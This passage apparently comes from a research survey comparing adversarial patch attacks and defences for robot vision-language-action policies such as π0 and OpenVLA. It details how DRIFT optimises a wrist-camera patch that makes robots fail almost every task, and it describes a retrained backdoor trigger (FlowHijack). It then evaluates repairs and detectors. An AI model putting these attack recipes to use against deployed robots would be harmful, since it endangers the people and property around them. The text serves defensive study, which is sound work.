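The example favors the robot in one respect, because a real patch stays in view during all ten steps. The network reuses the same patched image, so it can make a new error at every step. Ten velocity errors of 1 would add up to a shift of 1 if nothing corrected them. If there were only one correct action and the network corrected earlier errors perfectly, the final shift would still be only 0.1.

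A patch can also make the network steer toward the wrong action. This is worse than adding an error to the velocity, because each step's correction then moves the output closer to that action.

FastWAM, the world action model that Lu, Jiang and colleagues attacked, is a good test of the smoothing explanation. Its action head uses flow matching with ten steps, like π0's (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Fast-WAM*). *LoopedWAM* (2026), which uses the same basic design, explains that the model processes the current image once per query and stores the result for the action head to reread at every step. Damaged image features therefore reach all ten steps unchanged. The patch by Lu, Jiang and colleagues made FastWAM fail every attempt, so the ten denoising steps did not protect it.

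They also measured how much of the damage reached the actions by restoring the clean output of one attention layer in the encoder and leaving the rest of the patched calculation alone. About 33% of the change in the encoder's output and about 32% of the change in the action remained. A head that filtered out small disturbances should have reduced the change in the action further. This is one intervention on 48 robot states, but it suggests that FastWAM's head passes on damage roughly in proportion to its size.

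The patch also pushed the commands in a consistent direction. It suppressed lifting, moved the arm downwards and shifted the gripper towards opening, although the attack did not specify an action. Lu, Jiang and colleagues modelled each patched command as a mixture of the clean command and one fixed pose, which explained 78.2% of the variation in 1,500 pairs of commands. The patch therefore seems to have shifted the head's output towards a wrong target more than it added noise. When they removed the patch, the gripper commands began to recover at the next query, though this did not reverse earlier drops.

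But Lu, Jiang and colleagues had FastWAM's exact encoder weights, while Pang and colleagues had only the public ancestor of π0.5. Given the FastWAM result, Pang and colleagues' other explanation, that robot training moved the encoder too far from that ancestor, looks more plausible than smoothing.

Security researchers had met the same difficulty with diffusion policies. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) notes that chained denoising steps and randomness make such policies harder to attack than ordinary networks, and presents attacks that succeed when the attacker has all the weights. Kalra and colleagues found Diffusion Policy somewhat more resilient than the simplest methods they tested, but their white-box noise still cut average task success by at least 65% for every method.

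### DRIFT attacks the velocity

Tae and Lee optimise a patch to change the velocity at the first of π0's ten steps. For each camera frame, the program starts from random noise ε and calculates the velocity twice, once with the clean observation o and once with the patched observation o′. It then changes the patch to increase

‖v(ε, o′) − v(ε, o)‖²

The noise is the same in both calculations, so any difference in velocity comes from the picture. Each update needs one pass through the action head instead of ten. The attacker must have all of the policy's weights, but the finished patch works on every task without further access.

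The patch sits at the bottom centre of the wrist camera's image, where the gripper is. This position is convenient for an attacker because the camera moves with the gripper, so a sticker there would stay in the same place in the image. On π0, the patch is 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist image. Tae and Lee estimate that a physical patch would measure 2 to 3 centimetres, but they pasted theirs into the images digitally and did not test a printed one. The attack does not change the main camera's image or the joint angles.

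They optimised each patch on 696 wrist-camera frames from the Spatial suite and tested it on all four LIBERO suites, with 100 attempts per suite and three random seeds. Without a patch, π0 succeeded in 95.0% of attempts and π0.5 in 97.3%. The table gives the relative attack success rate (labelled "tasks broken") and the average change in the action, as a percentage of the largest possible change.

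| Patch | π0: tasks broken | π0: action change | π0.5: tasks broken | π0.5: action change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.7 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| UADA | 13.2 | 4.3 | 30.5 | 3.9 |
| EDPA | 25.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| DRIFT | 99.8 | 8.5 | 99.3 | 20.0 |

The patches for π0.5 are 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the wrist image, because π0.5 was harder to break. EDPA also uses a 64-pixel patch on π0, because its 32-pixel patch did not work.

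DRIFT made both policies fail almost every task. The random patch was almost harmless, so covering part of the picture explains very little of this. The result also counts against the idea that wrist-camera data protected π0. Training on that data may have made its encoder depend less on the outside view of the arm, but it did not make the wrist view safe.

The robot tended to fail by closing its gripper too early. In five attempts that Tae and Lee examined, the gripper closed within the first seven control steps, compared with around step 46 without the patch. The arm kept moving, but on average it came no closer than 18.6 cm to the object. Tae and Lee call this a phantom grasp. Closing the gripper now and closing it later are both reasonable actions, so an early nudge could strongly affect which one the robot takes, though Tae and Lee did not test that explanation.

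The attack also has a sharp threshold. Tae and Lee limited how much each pixel could differ from a plain grey patch. The attack broke at most 8.2% of tasks when the limit was 5% of the brightness range, but 97% when it was 10%.

### Did the older attacks get a fair test?

Tae and Lee gave every method the same budget of 500 updates. That is fair as a comparison of how quickly the methods work, but Xu and colleagues gave EDPA far more updates and a second patch. Three studies have now run EDPA on π0, with different results:

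| Study | Set-up | Tasks broken on π0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A 50-pixel patch in each of two views, up to 50,000 updates | 37 |
| Tae and Lee | A 64-pixel patch in the wrist view, 500 updates | 25 |
| Wang, Li and Xu | Patches optimised on Spatial images only | 11 |

The first and last figures are calculated from average success rates. All the figures are far below DRIFT's 99.8%, so EDPA does seem to be weak against π0. The 1.5% on π0.5 is less informative. That patch did less harm than random noise and hardly changed the robot's actions, possibly because 500 updates were too few to disturb the encoder much.

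UADA's results also varied widely across the three seeds. On π0.5's Spatial suite, it broke an average of 34.7% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 46.2 percentage points. Results of 100%, 2% and 2% would give these figures, so apparently one patch broke nearly every task and the other two almost none. The other suites have similar spreads.

Tae and Lee's version of UADA targets the finished action, after all ten steps. If one UADA patch in three can disable π0.5, then attacking the finished action can work, but the optimiser often fails to find an effective patch in 500 updates. Attacking the first step may help mostly by making the search easier.

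### Why attacking more steps makes the patch weaker

Tae and Lee found that a patch did more harm to π0 when it was optimised against one step than against several. The attack broke 99.8% of tasks when it targeted only the first step, 77.5% when it targeted the first three and 79.7% when it targeted the first five. The results of the multi-step attacks also varied much more from seed to seed.

The program attacks only one step when it calculates the patch, but the finished patch stays in the camera's view throughout and can affect all ten steps.

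Their explanation is that different steps require conflicting changes to the patch. For each step, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would alter the velocity at that step. The gradients for neighbouring steps point in similar directions, but those for the first and last steps have a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so a change that strengthens the attack at one end tends to weaken it at the other. For example, if the first step's gradient for a pixel is +3 and the last step's is −4, the sum is −1, so the program moves the pixel in the direction that weakens the attack on the first step.

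Tae and Lee measure the conflict by dividing the length of the summed gradient by the total length of the separate gradients. The ratio is 1 if all the gradients agree, and it was 0.94 for three steps, 0.88 for five and 0.45 for ten. The program uses only the gradient's sign, so a shorter gradient doesn't slow it down, and the conflict can do harm only by reversing the direction some pixels move. The ratios therefore understate or overstate the problem, depending on the pixel.

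Better evidence comes from an experiment with PCGrad, a method that removes the conflicting parts of gradients before adding them. With PCGrad, the share of tasks broken rose from 92% to 100% for three-step windows and from 77% to 100% for five-step windows, but only from 14.9% to 30.9% for the full ten-step sequence. Gradient conflict therefore seems to explain the drop in attack success for short windows, while something else also makes the full sequence hard to attack.

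The choice of step also matters. Patches optimised against any one of the first six steps broke nearly all tasks, but those optimised against any one of the last four broke almost none. By then the action is nearly finished, and the image may have little influence on the remaining corrections.

Tae and Lee tested how an early error affects later steps by letting the patch affect the velocity at a single step and using the clean image for the other nine. The deviation from an early step faded at first and then grew about threefold, despite the clean image. The two-action example above follows the same pattern. Tae and Lee report this for the velocity and not for task success, so it isn't known whether a patch visible only during the first step would make the robot fail.

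The idea that early errors grow comes from *FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In their backdoor attack, the attacker retrains the policy so that a harmless-looking trigger, such as an upside-down cup, sets off a harmful movement. The retraining changes the velocity only for τ between 0 and 0.4, and An and colleagues argue that the remaining steps naturally amplify the error. The arithmetic above suggests that amplification is possible but not automatic.

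An and colleagues found that a window of 0.4 worked best, and according to Tae and Lee the backdoor largely fails if the window is much narrower. This probably differs from DRIFT because a backdoor attacker has to train a new behaviour into the network, which takes examples at many noise levels, while a patch attacker only has to find an input that the unmodified network handles badly.

### Does DRIFT clear the encoder?

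In π0 and π0.5, the image reaches the action head only through the vision encoder, so DRIFT's patch can change the velocity only by changing the visual tokens. DRIFT uses the action head to choose which token changes to aim for, but the encoder still has to produce them. DRIFT's success therefore does not by itself show that the models' weakness lies in the action head.

The comparison with EDPA suggests that a large change in the visual tokens isn't necessarily harmful. Suppose a shift of 1 in one direction of a token changes the velocity by 1, while the same shift in another direction changes it by only 0.01. A shift of 10 in the second direction then changes the velocity by 0.1, a tenth as much as a shift of 1 in the first. EDPA's losses favour the larger shift because they don't depend on the action head, while DRIFT's loss favours the smaller one.

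This account is plausible, but nobody has published the measurement that would confirm it, which is how far DRIFT moves the visual tokens. Tae and Lee report only changes in the action and in attention, and the other attack studies discussed here did not test DRIFT. If DRIFT moves the tokens less than EDPA does, its advantage comes from better targeting. If it moves them more, 500 updates of EDPA may have produced a weak patch. The closest evidence is the arm-like tokens that Wang, Li and Xu found under UADA, which show that attacking a quantity computed late in the model can cause a large change in its earlier stages.

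Tae and Lee's attention measurements show that the damage passes through the vision-language part of the policy. In a task where π0 had to pick up a black bowl, they measured how much of the attention from the word "bowl" went to the part of the wrist image where the patch goes. The share rose from 1.7% without the patch, below the 3.5% expected by chance, to between 28 and 33% with it. Xu and colleagues saw a similar shift in OpenVLA under EDPA, so the two policies may fail partly for the same reason despite their different action heads.

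DRIFT's patch seems to depend on fine detail reaching the encoder, and JPEG compression discards such detail. At moderate compression (quality 50), the attack's success fell to 2% of tasks, though it recovered to 28.7% when the attacker included the compression in the optimisation. Compression would not weaken the effect of a coarse object in the scene so easily.

DRIFT patches also transfer poorly. A 32-pixel patch made on π0 broke 0.4% of π0.5's tasks, and a 64-pixel one broke 8.9%, compared with 6.5% for random noise of that size. In the other direction, a patch made on π0.5 broke 24.7% of π0's tasks, about as many as EDPA did with direct access to π0. The two policies share an ancestor and a type of action head, but that isn't enough to make one patch work on both. An attacker with the full weights of either policy can still break that policy.

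### Which policies and inputs are most fragile?

Tae and Lee present DRIFT as a reply to a benchmark in which π0 held up better than OpenVLA. In *RobustVLA* (2025, later presented at ICLR 2026), Guo, Wu and colleagues tested policies in LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance, including motor noise, dead camera pixels and reworded instructions. The table groups the disturbances by what they affect and gives π0's unweighted mean success rate for each group.

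| What the disturbance affects | Kinds | π0's average success rate (%) | Most harmful kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 96.0 | – |
| The robot's movements | 5 | 44.5 | Constant bias (23.0) |
| Camera images | 6 | 62.6 | Dead pixels (20.8) |
| Surroundings | 3 | 74.8 | External force (37.1) |
| Instruction | 3 | 80.9 | Replaced words (78.7) |

The policy was most fragile to noise in the robot's own movements. Noise equal to 2.5% of the maximum movement cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% the policy failed completely. Guo and colleagues explain that one bad movement can take the robot into a situation that its training demonstrations never covered, where it makes further mistakes. The action head can't smooth out this noise because it occurs after the head has finished.

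This helps explain how DRIFT could break nearly every task on π0 while changing the action by an average of only 8.5%. The size of the change isn't the only thing that matters, since a random patch changed the action by 3.6% and did almost no harm. In the benchmark, a constant bias was the most harmful action disturbance and uniform noise the least, although the two may not have been equally strong. A patch that always pushes the arm the same way probably does more damage than one that makes it shake.

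Guo and colleagues report that π0 beat OpenVLA by 27.9 points across the disturbances. Much of that gap probably exists on clean inputs too, where π0 succeeded 96.0% of the time and Kim and colleagues measured 76.5% for OpenVLA on the same suites.

The comparison with π0-FAST isolates the action head better, because π0-FAST has the same vision-language model as π0 but outputs discrete tokens. π0 beat it by 5.1 points, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that π0's type of head is an advantage. π0-FAST also got worse faster as the noise increased. But the 5.1-point lead is modest and concerns ordinary disturbances. None of the benchmark's image disturbances is an optimised patch, so π0's good results there don't contradict its collapse under DRIFT.

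Guo and colleagues found that training π0 to act consistently under disturbed inputs protected it from disturbed images far better than training it to withstand only the worst-case errors in its actions. Its average success rate with disturbed images was 62.6% before either kind of training, 62.0% after training on action errors, and 87.0% after training on disturbed inputs. However, the tests included kinds of disturbance that the policy had trained on.

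*LIBERO-Plus*, which tested more policies, found that performance dropped most when the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting pose changed. Changing the instruction did less harm, apparently because the policies relied on the scene to work out the task. Robustness also varied with each policy's architecture and training, so having a flow-matching head doesn't by itself reliably predict how robust a robot will be.

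## Does repairing the encoder alone restore the policy?

Researchers can also look for the fault by changing only the vision encoder and leaving the language model and action head unchanged. If the robot then completes its tasks with a patch in view, much of the fault was probably in the encoder.

The later parts of the policy receive the picture only as visual tokens, so an encoder that gave the same tokens for a patched image as for a clean one would restore any policy, even one whose language model overreacts to slightly unusual tokens. A successful repair therefore shows that an encoder can learn to remove most of the patch's effect, and that the rest of the policy still works when its input is good. It does not show that the rest of the policy is robust to unusual tokens. A failed repair is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too weak.

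### Training the encoder against EDPA patches

Xu and colleagues tried this on OpenVLA, the least robust of the three policies they attacked. Their method, adversarial fine-tuning, keeps a frozen copy of the policy's own encoder, E_orig, and trains another copy, E, to minimise

½ · ‖E(v) − E_orig(v)‖² + ½ · ‖E(v′) − E_orig(v)‖²

Here v is a clean image and v′ is the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the new encoder's output for the clean image close to the original encoder's, and the second pulls its output for the patched image towards the same target. Suppose the original encoder gives the token (3, 4) for the clean image. If the new encoder gives (3, 5) for the clean image and (0, 4) for the patched one, the squared distances are 1 and 9, and the loss is 5. Most of that loss comes from the patched image, so training mainly corrects the patched token.

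Both terms use the old encoder's clean output as their target, so the language model keeps receiving the kind of tokens it was trained on, and its weights don't have to change. E_orig is OpenVLA's encoder after robot training, so unlike ReVLA, this method does not restore the public SigLIP and DINOv2 weights.

In each training round, the program makes one EDPA update to the patch and then updates the encoder on images that contain it. Every 1,000 rounds, it replaces the patch with fresh random noise so that the encoder trains on many patterns instead of adapting to one. Each training patch therefore gets at most 1,000 updates, while a finished EDPA patch can have 50,000.

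The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in percent. The averages are simple means over the four suites.

| Patch | Original encoder, average | Repaired, Spatial | Repaired, Object | Repaired, Goal | Repaired, Long | Repaired, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 22.8 | 49.0 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 23.0 | 50.2 | 27.2 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 91.6 | 97.4 | 78.3 |
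| UPA | 97.4 | 46.6 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 86.7 | 61.4 |
| EDPA | 100 | 39.4 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 91.2 | 65.8 |

The repair lowered the average failure rate by 34.2 points against EDPA, 36.0 against UPA and 19.1 against UADA, though the encoder had trained only on EDPA patches. It raised the failure rate without a patch by about 1.5 points. For random noise, Xu and colleagues report an improvement of 21.5 points in their text, but the figures in their table give about 19.6.

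The recovery was much weaker on longer tasks. With an EDPA patch in view, the repaired policy completed 74% as many Spatial tasks as it did without a patch, but only 50% as many Object tasks, 34% as many Goal tasks and 17% as many Long tasks. Small errors left after the repair have more time to add up in a long task.

With random noise, by contrast, the repaired policy did almost as well as with no patch. Noise patches had lowered OpenVLA's score by about 21 points in these tests. Much of that drop must have come from the encoder's reaction to the patch rather than from hidden objects, because training can't recover the pixels behind a patch. The encoder may also have learned to guess what lies behind the patch, since the loss trains it to produce clean tokens even for covered squares and each LIBERO suite has only ten tasks. Xu and colleagues warn that the training could harm the encoder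 when a patch covers an important object.

### New patches and new attacks

Xu and colleagues don't state whether they made new patches to attack the repaired encoder. The omission matters, since an encoder can resist old patches just because they no longer fit its weights.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, repaired OpenVLA-OFT's Goal and Long models with Xu and colleagues' method. They attacked the repaired models first with EDPA patches made on the unrepaired models, then with new patches made on the repaired ones over another 50,000 updates. On Goal, the repaired model's success rate fell from 96.2% with the old patches to 85.4% with the new ones. On Long, it fell from 85.2% to 43.8%. The unrepaired models succeeded in only 22.2% and 10.0% of attempts under attack, so the repair did help, but more than half of its apparent gain on Long came from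 testing with the old patches.

The same check may explain a discrepancy on OpenVLA. With old patches, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 60.4% on Goal and 27.6% on Long for the repaired policy, whereas Xu and colleagues' own figures correspond to 26.1% and 8.8%. Xu and colleagues may have used new patches, but other differences in set-up could also explain the gap.

The repair does worse against a different kind of attack. An overlapping team, Zhang and colleagues, had earlier built Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), the patch that draws the policy's attention to itself, and trained it with two additional losses similar to EDPA's. AGSD made OpenVLA-OFT fail 97.7% of attempts on average and π0 62.6%, compared with 64.8% and 46.1% for EDPA with a patch of the same size. OpenVLA with Xu and colleagues' repair still failed 96.6% of attempts under AGSD.

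### Repairing where the policy looks

The team's own repair, Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF), also changes only the vision encoder. It compares the encoder being trained, which receives a disturbed image, with a frozen original that receives the clean image.

One of its three losses keeps each token pointing in the same direction as the original's. The second, which has the largest weight, applies further down the policy. It compares how the tokens from which OpenVLA computes its action spread their attention over the image squares in the two cases. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two spreads are identical. If the action tokens should give 90% of their attention to the bowl and 10% to the table, and a patch reverses those shares, the divergence is 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69.

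The third loss preserves the similarities between pairs of squares, mainly pairs in which both squares matter to the instruction. If two squares have importance scores of 0.9, their pair has a weight of (0.9 × 0.9)², or about 0.66. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has a weight of about 0.008, which is 81 times smaller.

With this repair, OpenVLA failed 28.6% of attempts under AGSD, compared with 23.5% without a patch. Zhang and colleagues made these patches using the repaired encoder, so the result doesn't depend on patches made for the original one. The failure rate was again highest on Long, at 56.8%, but it was already 46.6% there without a patch.

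They also removed one loss at a time and measured failure rates on the Spatial suite:

| Encoder | No patch | Random patch | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 14.2 | 35.8 | 100 |
| SARF | 14.4 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| SARF without the attention loss | 14.2 | 44.6 | 87.5 |
| SARF without the pair-similarity loss | 14.0 | 21.5 | 35.8 |
| SARF without the token-direction loss | 31.6 | 34.9 | 37.2 |

Without the attention loss, SARF only keeps tokens close to their originals, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues' repair does, and it failed in much the same way. Even a small remaining error can do harm if it lies in a direction that strongly affects the language model's attention. This complicates the causal reading, because SARF changed only the encoder's weights but needed the language model during training to identify which errors to remove.

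AGSD is also a favorable test for SARF, because it attacks the attention that SARF's main loss protects. The paper doesn't report versions of UADA or EDPA regenerated against the repaired encoder, and it leaves adaptive attacks by other groups to future work. Its figures for Xu and colleagues' repair under the older attacks match the original paper's to the decimal, which suggests that the team copied them instead of rerunning the tests.

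On a real PiPER arm, the average success rate over three tasks was 72% without a patch and 23% with a printed AGSD patch. With the patch present, Xu and colleagues' repair raised the rate to 40.7%, and SARF raised it to 65%. Each average covers 100 attempts per task. Every version of the policy faced the same printed patch, so the experiment did not test an attacker who adapts the patch to each version.

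### Copying a repair from one task to another

A repair can be stored as a list of weight changes. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each encoder's original weights from its repaired weights and added the difference to the encoder of a policy tuned for other tasks. They learned the changes on the Spatial and Object suites and applied them to Goal and Long. This transfer needs no patches or training for the new tasks, but it only works between encoders with the same layout and starting weights.

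The changes from the Spatial and Object repairs were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.094, so averaging them to combine the repairs gave a shorter result. The average had a length of 7.84, compared with a mean of 10.6 for the originals, and Zhang and colleagues multiplied it by 1.352 to restore the length.

The table gives success rates in percent for OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA patches in both camera views. "Old" patches were made on the unrepaired policy and "new" ones on the version under attack.

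| Encoder | Goal, no patch | Goal, old | Goal, new | Long, no patch | Long, old | Long, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Plus Spatial repair | 93.0 | 87.2 | 72.6 | 90.2 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
| Plus average of both | 94.6 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| Plus rescaled average | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Repaired on its own suite | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

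The rescaled changes did nearly as well as a repair made for the suite itself, but their size had to be about right. Adding both lists in full, which doubles the average, lowered success with old patches to 74.2% on Goal and 54.4% on Long, and also hurt performance without a patch.

This method moves every part of the encoder that the repairs changed. Zhang and colleagues also divided the encoder's weights into 53 groups, including its transformer blocks. Of the 51 groups that had changed, they moved only the 26 whose changes agreed best between Spatial and Object. With old patches, this version succeeded in 80.8% of attempts on Goal and 58.2% on Long. Scaling up the movement to the same total length as in the full method raised these figures to 89.4% and 70.6%, still below the full method's 95.4% and 79.4%. The useful changes are apparently not confined to the weights on which the two repairs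 agree.

A repair from two suites also protects two others, which suggests that the models share one weakness. All four descend from OpenVLA-7B and trained on pictures of the same arm, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the weakness comes from the base model or the pictures.

The study also attacked one camera at a time, and the results help explain why a second camera protects a policy. On Goal, the unrepaired OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.8% of attempts with a patch only in the main view, 61.4% with one only in the wrist view and 22.2% with patches in both. On Long, the figures were 68.4%, 48.2% and 10.0%. This policy can make up for much of the damage to one view when the other is clean, particularly when the clean view is the wrist camera's.

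Repairs copied to other policies also helped. With old patches in view, π0's success rate on Goal was 49.6% with its original encoder and 89.8% with the rescaled average added. On Long, the rate rose from 32.8% to 71.4%, but success without a patch fell from 81.0% to 75.8%. None of these repairs has been tested against DRIFT, the attack by Tae and Lee that breaks 99.8% of the tasks π0 can otherwise complete. A repair trained on EDPA may not help much against DRIFT, because the two attacks are designed to change the visual tokens in different ways. Extending SARF to π0 would take more work, since SARF's designers chose OpenVLA because they could read the attention from its action tokens directly.

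A copied repair also has the same weaknesses as the original. Under AGSD, OpenVLA's success rates were 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long with changes learned using Xu and colleagues' method, compared with 71.8% and 43.2% with changes learned using SARF. Developers would therefore have to train on a broad set of attacks before sharing a repair. Pang and colleagues propose a common bank of patches for each ancestor model, which developers would use to test and train every policy built on that model, but they have not tried this.

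In trials with π0 on the PiPER arm, the average success rate over four tasks was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with a printed EDPA patch. Copying repairs from two other tasks raised the rate with the patch to 45.8%, and repairing the encoder for the task itself instead raised it to 48.5%. Both rates were still well below the rate without a patch.

### Checking the picture against the joints

Wang, Li and Xu leave all the weights alone. Their defence checks whether the arm appears in the picture where the joint readings place it. It uses the scores described earlier, which measure how much each visual token resembles the arm rather than the background, and turns them into weights that add up to 1. The inconsistency score is

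D = √(Σ wₖ · dₖ²)

where wₖ is the weight of square k and dₖ is its distance from the nearest square in which the arm should be. If all the weight lies on the real arm, D is zero. If 20% of it lies on a patch ten squares away, D is √(0.2 × 100), or about 4.5.

When D exceeds a threshold, the program finds the pixels that contribute most to D, ignoring the area where the arm should be. It then blocks the worst squares one at a time until D falls below the threshold or it has blocked as many as it is allowed. Blocking a square stops the other squares from attending to it in every attention layer of the encoder.

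Wang, Li and Xu measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The new method's average AUROC ranged from 0.974 to 0.999 across eight attacks on OpenVLA, and from 0.950 to 0.998 across four attacks on π0. Deep kNN, a detector that only checks whether a frame's features look unfamiliar, did almost as well on optimised patches and slightly better on some of those for π0. On the phantom robot, the ordinary picture of a second arm, Deep kNN scored only 0.781 on OpenVLA and 0.713 on π0, compared with 0.974 and 0.950 for the new method.

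They set the threshold using clean training images with random noise patches pasted in, without any adversarial patches. With this threshold, the detector caught 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean frames. On π0, it caught 93.8% and raised false alarms on 0.9%.

The table gives average success rates in percent over the four LIBERO suites, with 100 attempts per suite.

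| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defence | π0, no defence | π0, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| EDPA | 0.3 | 62.0 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0.0 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 91.5 |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0 | 62.3 | 21.3 | 89.3 |
| Phantom robot | 4.0 | 60.3 | 45.3 | 83.0 |

These results are better evidence about the cause than retraining is, because the encoder, language model and action head all keep their weights. Blocking the influence of some squares was enough to bring OpenVLA back to within 8 points of its usual success rate. The rest of the picture evidently held most of what the robot needed, and the harm came largely from how the patch's squares affected other tokens. The paper describes the test as covering attacks "detected by our VPC detector", which might exclude attempts where the detector missed the patch. The detector would have missed few,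 so the effect should be small.

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to keep D low. Wang, Li and Xu simulated this by adding D to UADA's objective and making patches for OpenVLA on the Spatial suite. When D had a small weight, the patches worked but the detector still caught them. With a large weight, they were harder to detect but did little more harm than random noise. The same trade-off appeared in the experiment that penalised changes to the arm's tokens. This is encouraging, but it covers one attack on one policy, and Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that a patch could disturb the policy's view of an object without disturbing its view of the arm.

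DRIFT would be a harder test because its patch covers the gripper in the wrist camera's view, where arm-like tokens are expected. If the defence were applied to that camera, the patch might not increase D, and the blocking step would then skip its squares. When Wang, Li and Xu moved their patches closer to the arm, detection stayed above 0.9, but every patch was still at least one square away from it.

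On the WidowX arm, a UPA patch had cut success to 5 of 20 attempts. With the defence, which detected the patch in all 20 attempts, the robot completed 16.

### Moved cameras and changed lighting

Robots encounter moved cameras and different lighting far more often than adversarial patches. Researchers have repaired only the visual part of a policy for these changes too. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* adapts π0.5 to a new camera position using one demonstration per task.

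The smaller of its two methods multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in a visual token by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, leaving the encoder's weights unchanged. The factors and constants are the same for every token. For example, a token (2, −1, 4) with factors (1.5, 1, 0.75) and constants (0, 1, 0) becomes (3, 0, 3). This method has about 4,000 parameters. The larger method adds LoRA corrections inside π0.5's SigLIP encoder and has 4.7 million parameters. The paper compares both with LoRA training of the whole policy, which has 467 million.

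| Version of π0.5 | New camera position | New lighting | New textures | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 48.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Tokens rescaled and shifted | 87.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Encoder adapted | 90.8 | 96.8 | 97.1 | 94.6 |
| Whole policy adapted | 90.3 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.5 |

Of the four kinds of change tested on LIBERO, only moving the camera seriously reduced the policy's success rate. Lighting, textures and noise barely affected the unadapted policy, so there was almost nothing to repair. Nearly all of the study's gain in average success rate across the four, from 83.6% to 94.8%, therefore comes from the camera changes.

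When the camera was moved, adapting only the encoder worked as well as adapting the whole policy. Even a single fixed correction applied to every token recovered most of the lost performance. A scene viewed from another angle should produce different tokens, so the encoder was not necessarily faulty. Adaptation made the new tokens resemble the old ones, so the rest of the policy could use them.

The researchers also adapted π0.5 to a new camera position on a real Franka arm, using one demonstration. They report consistent success on five tasks but give no success rates. Neither method has been tested on patches, which are harder to handle than a moved camera because the attacker can make a new patch after the encoder changes.
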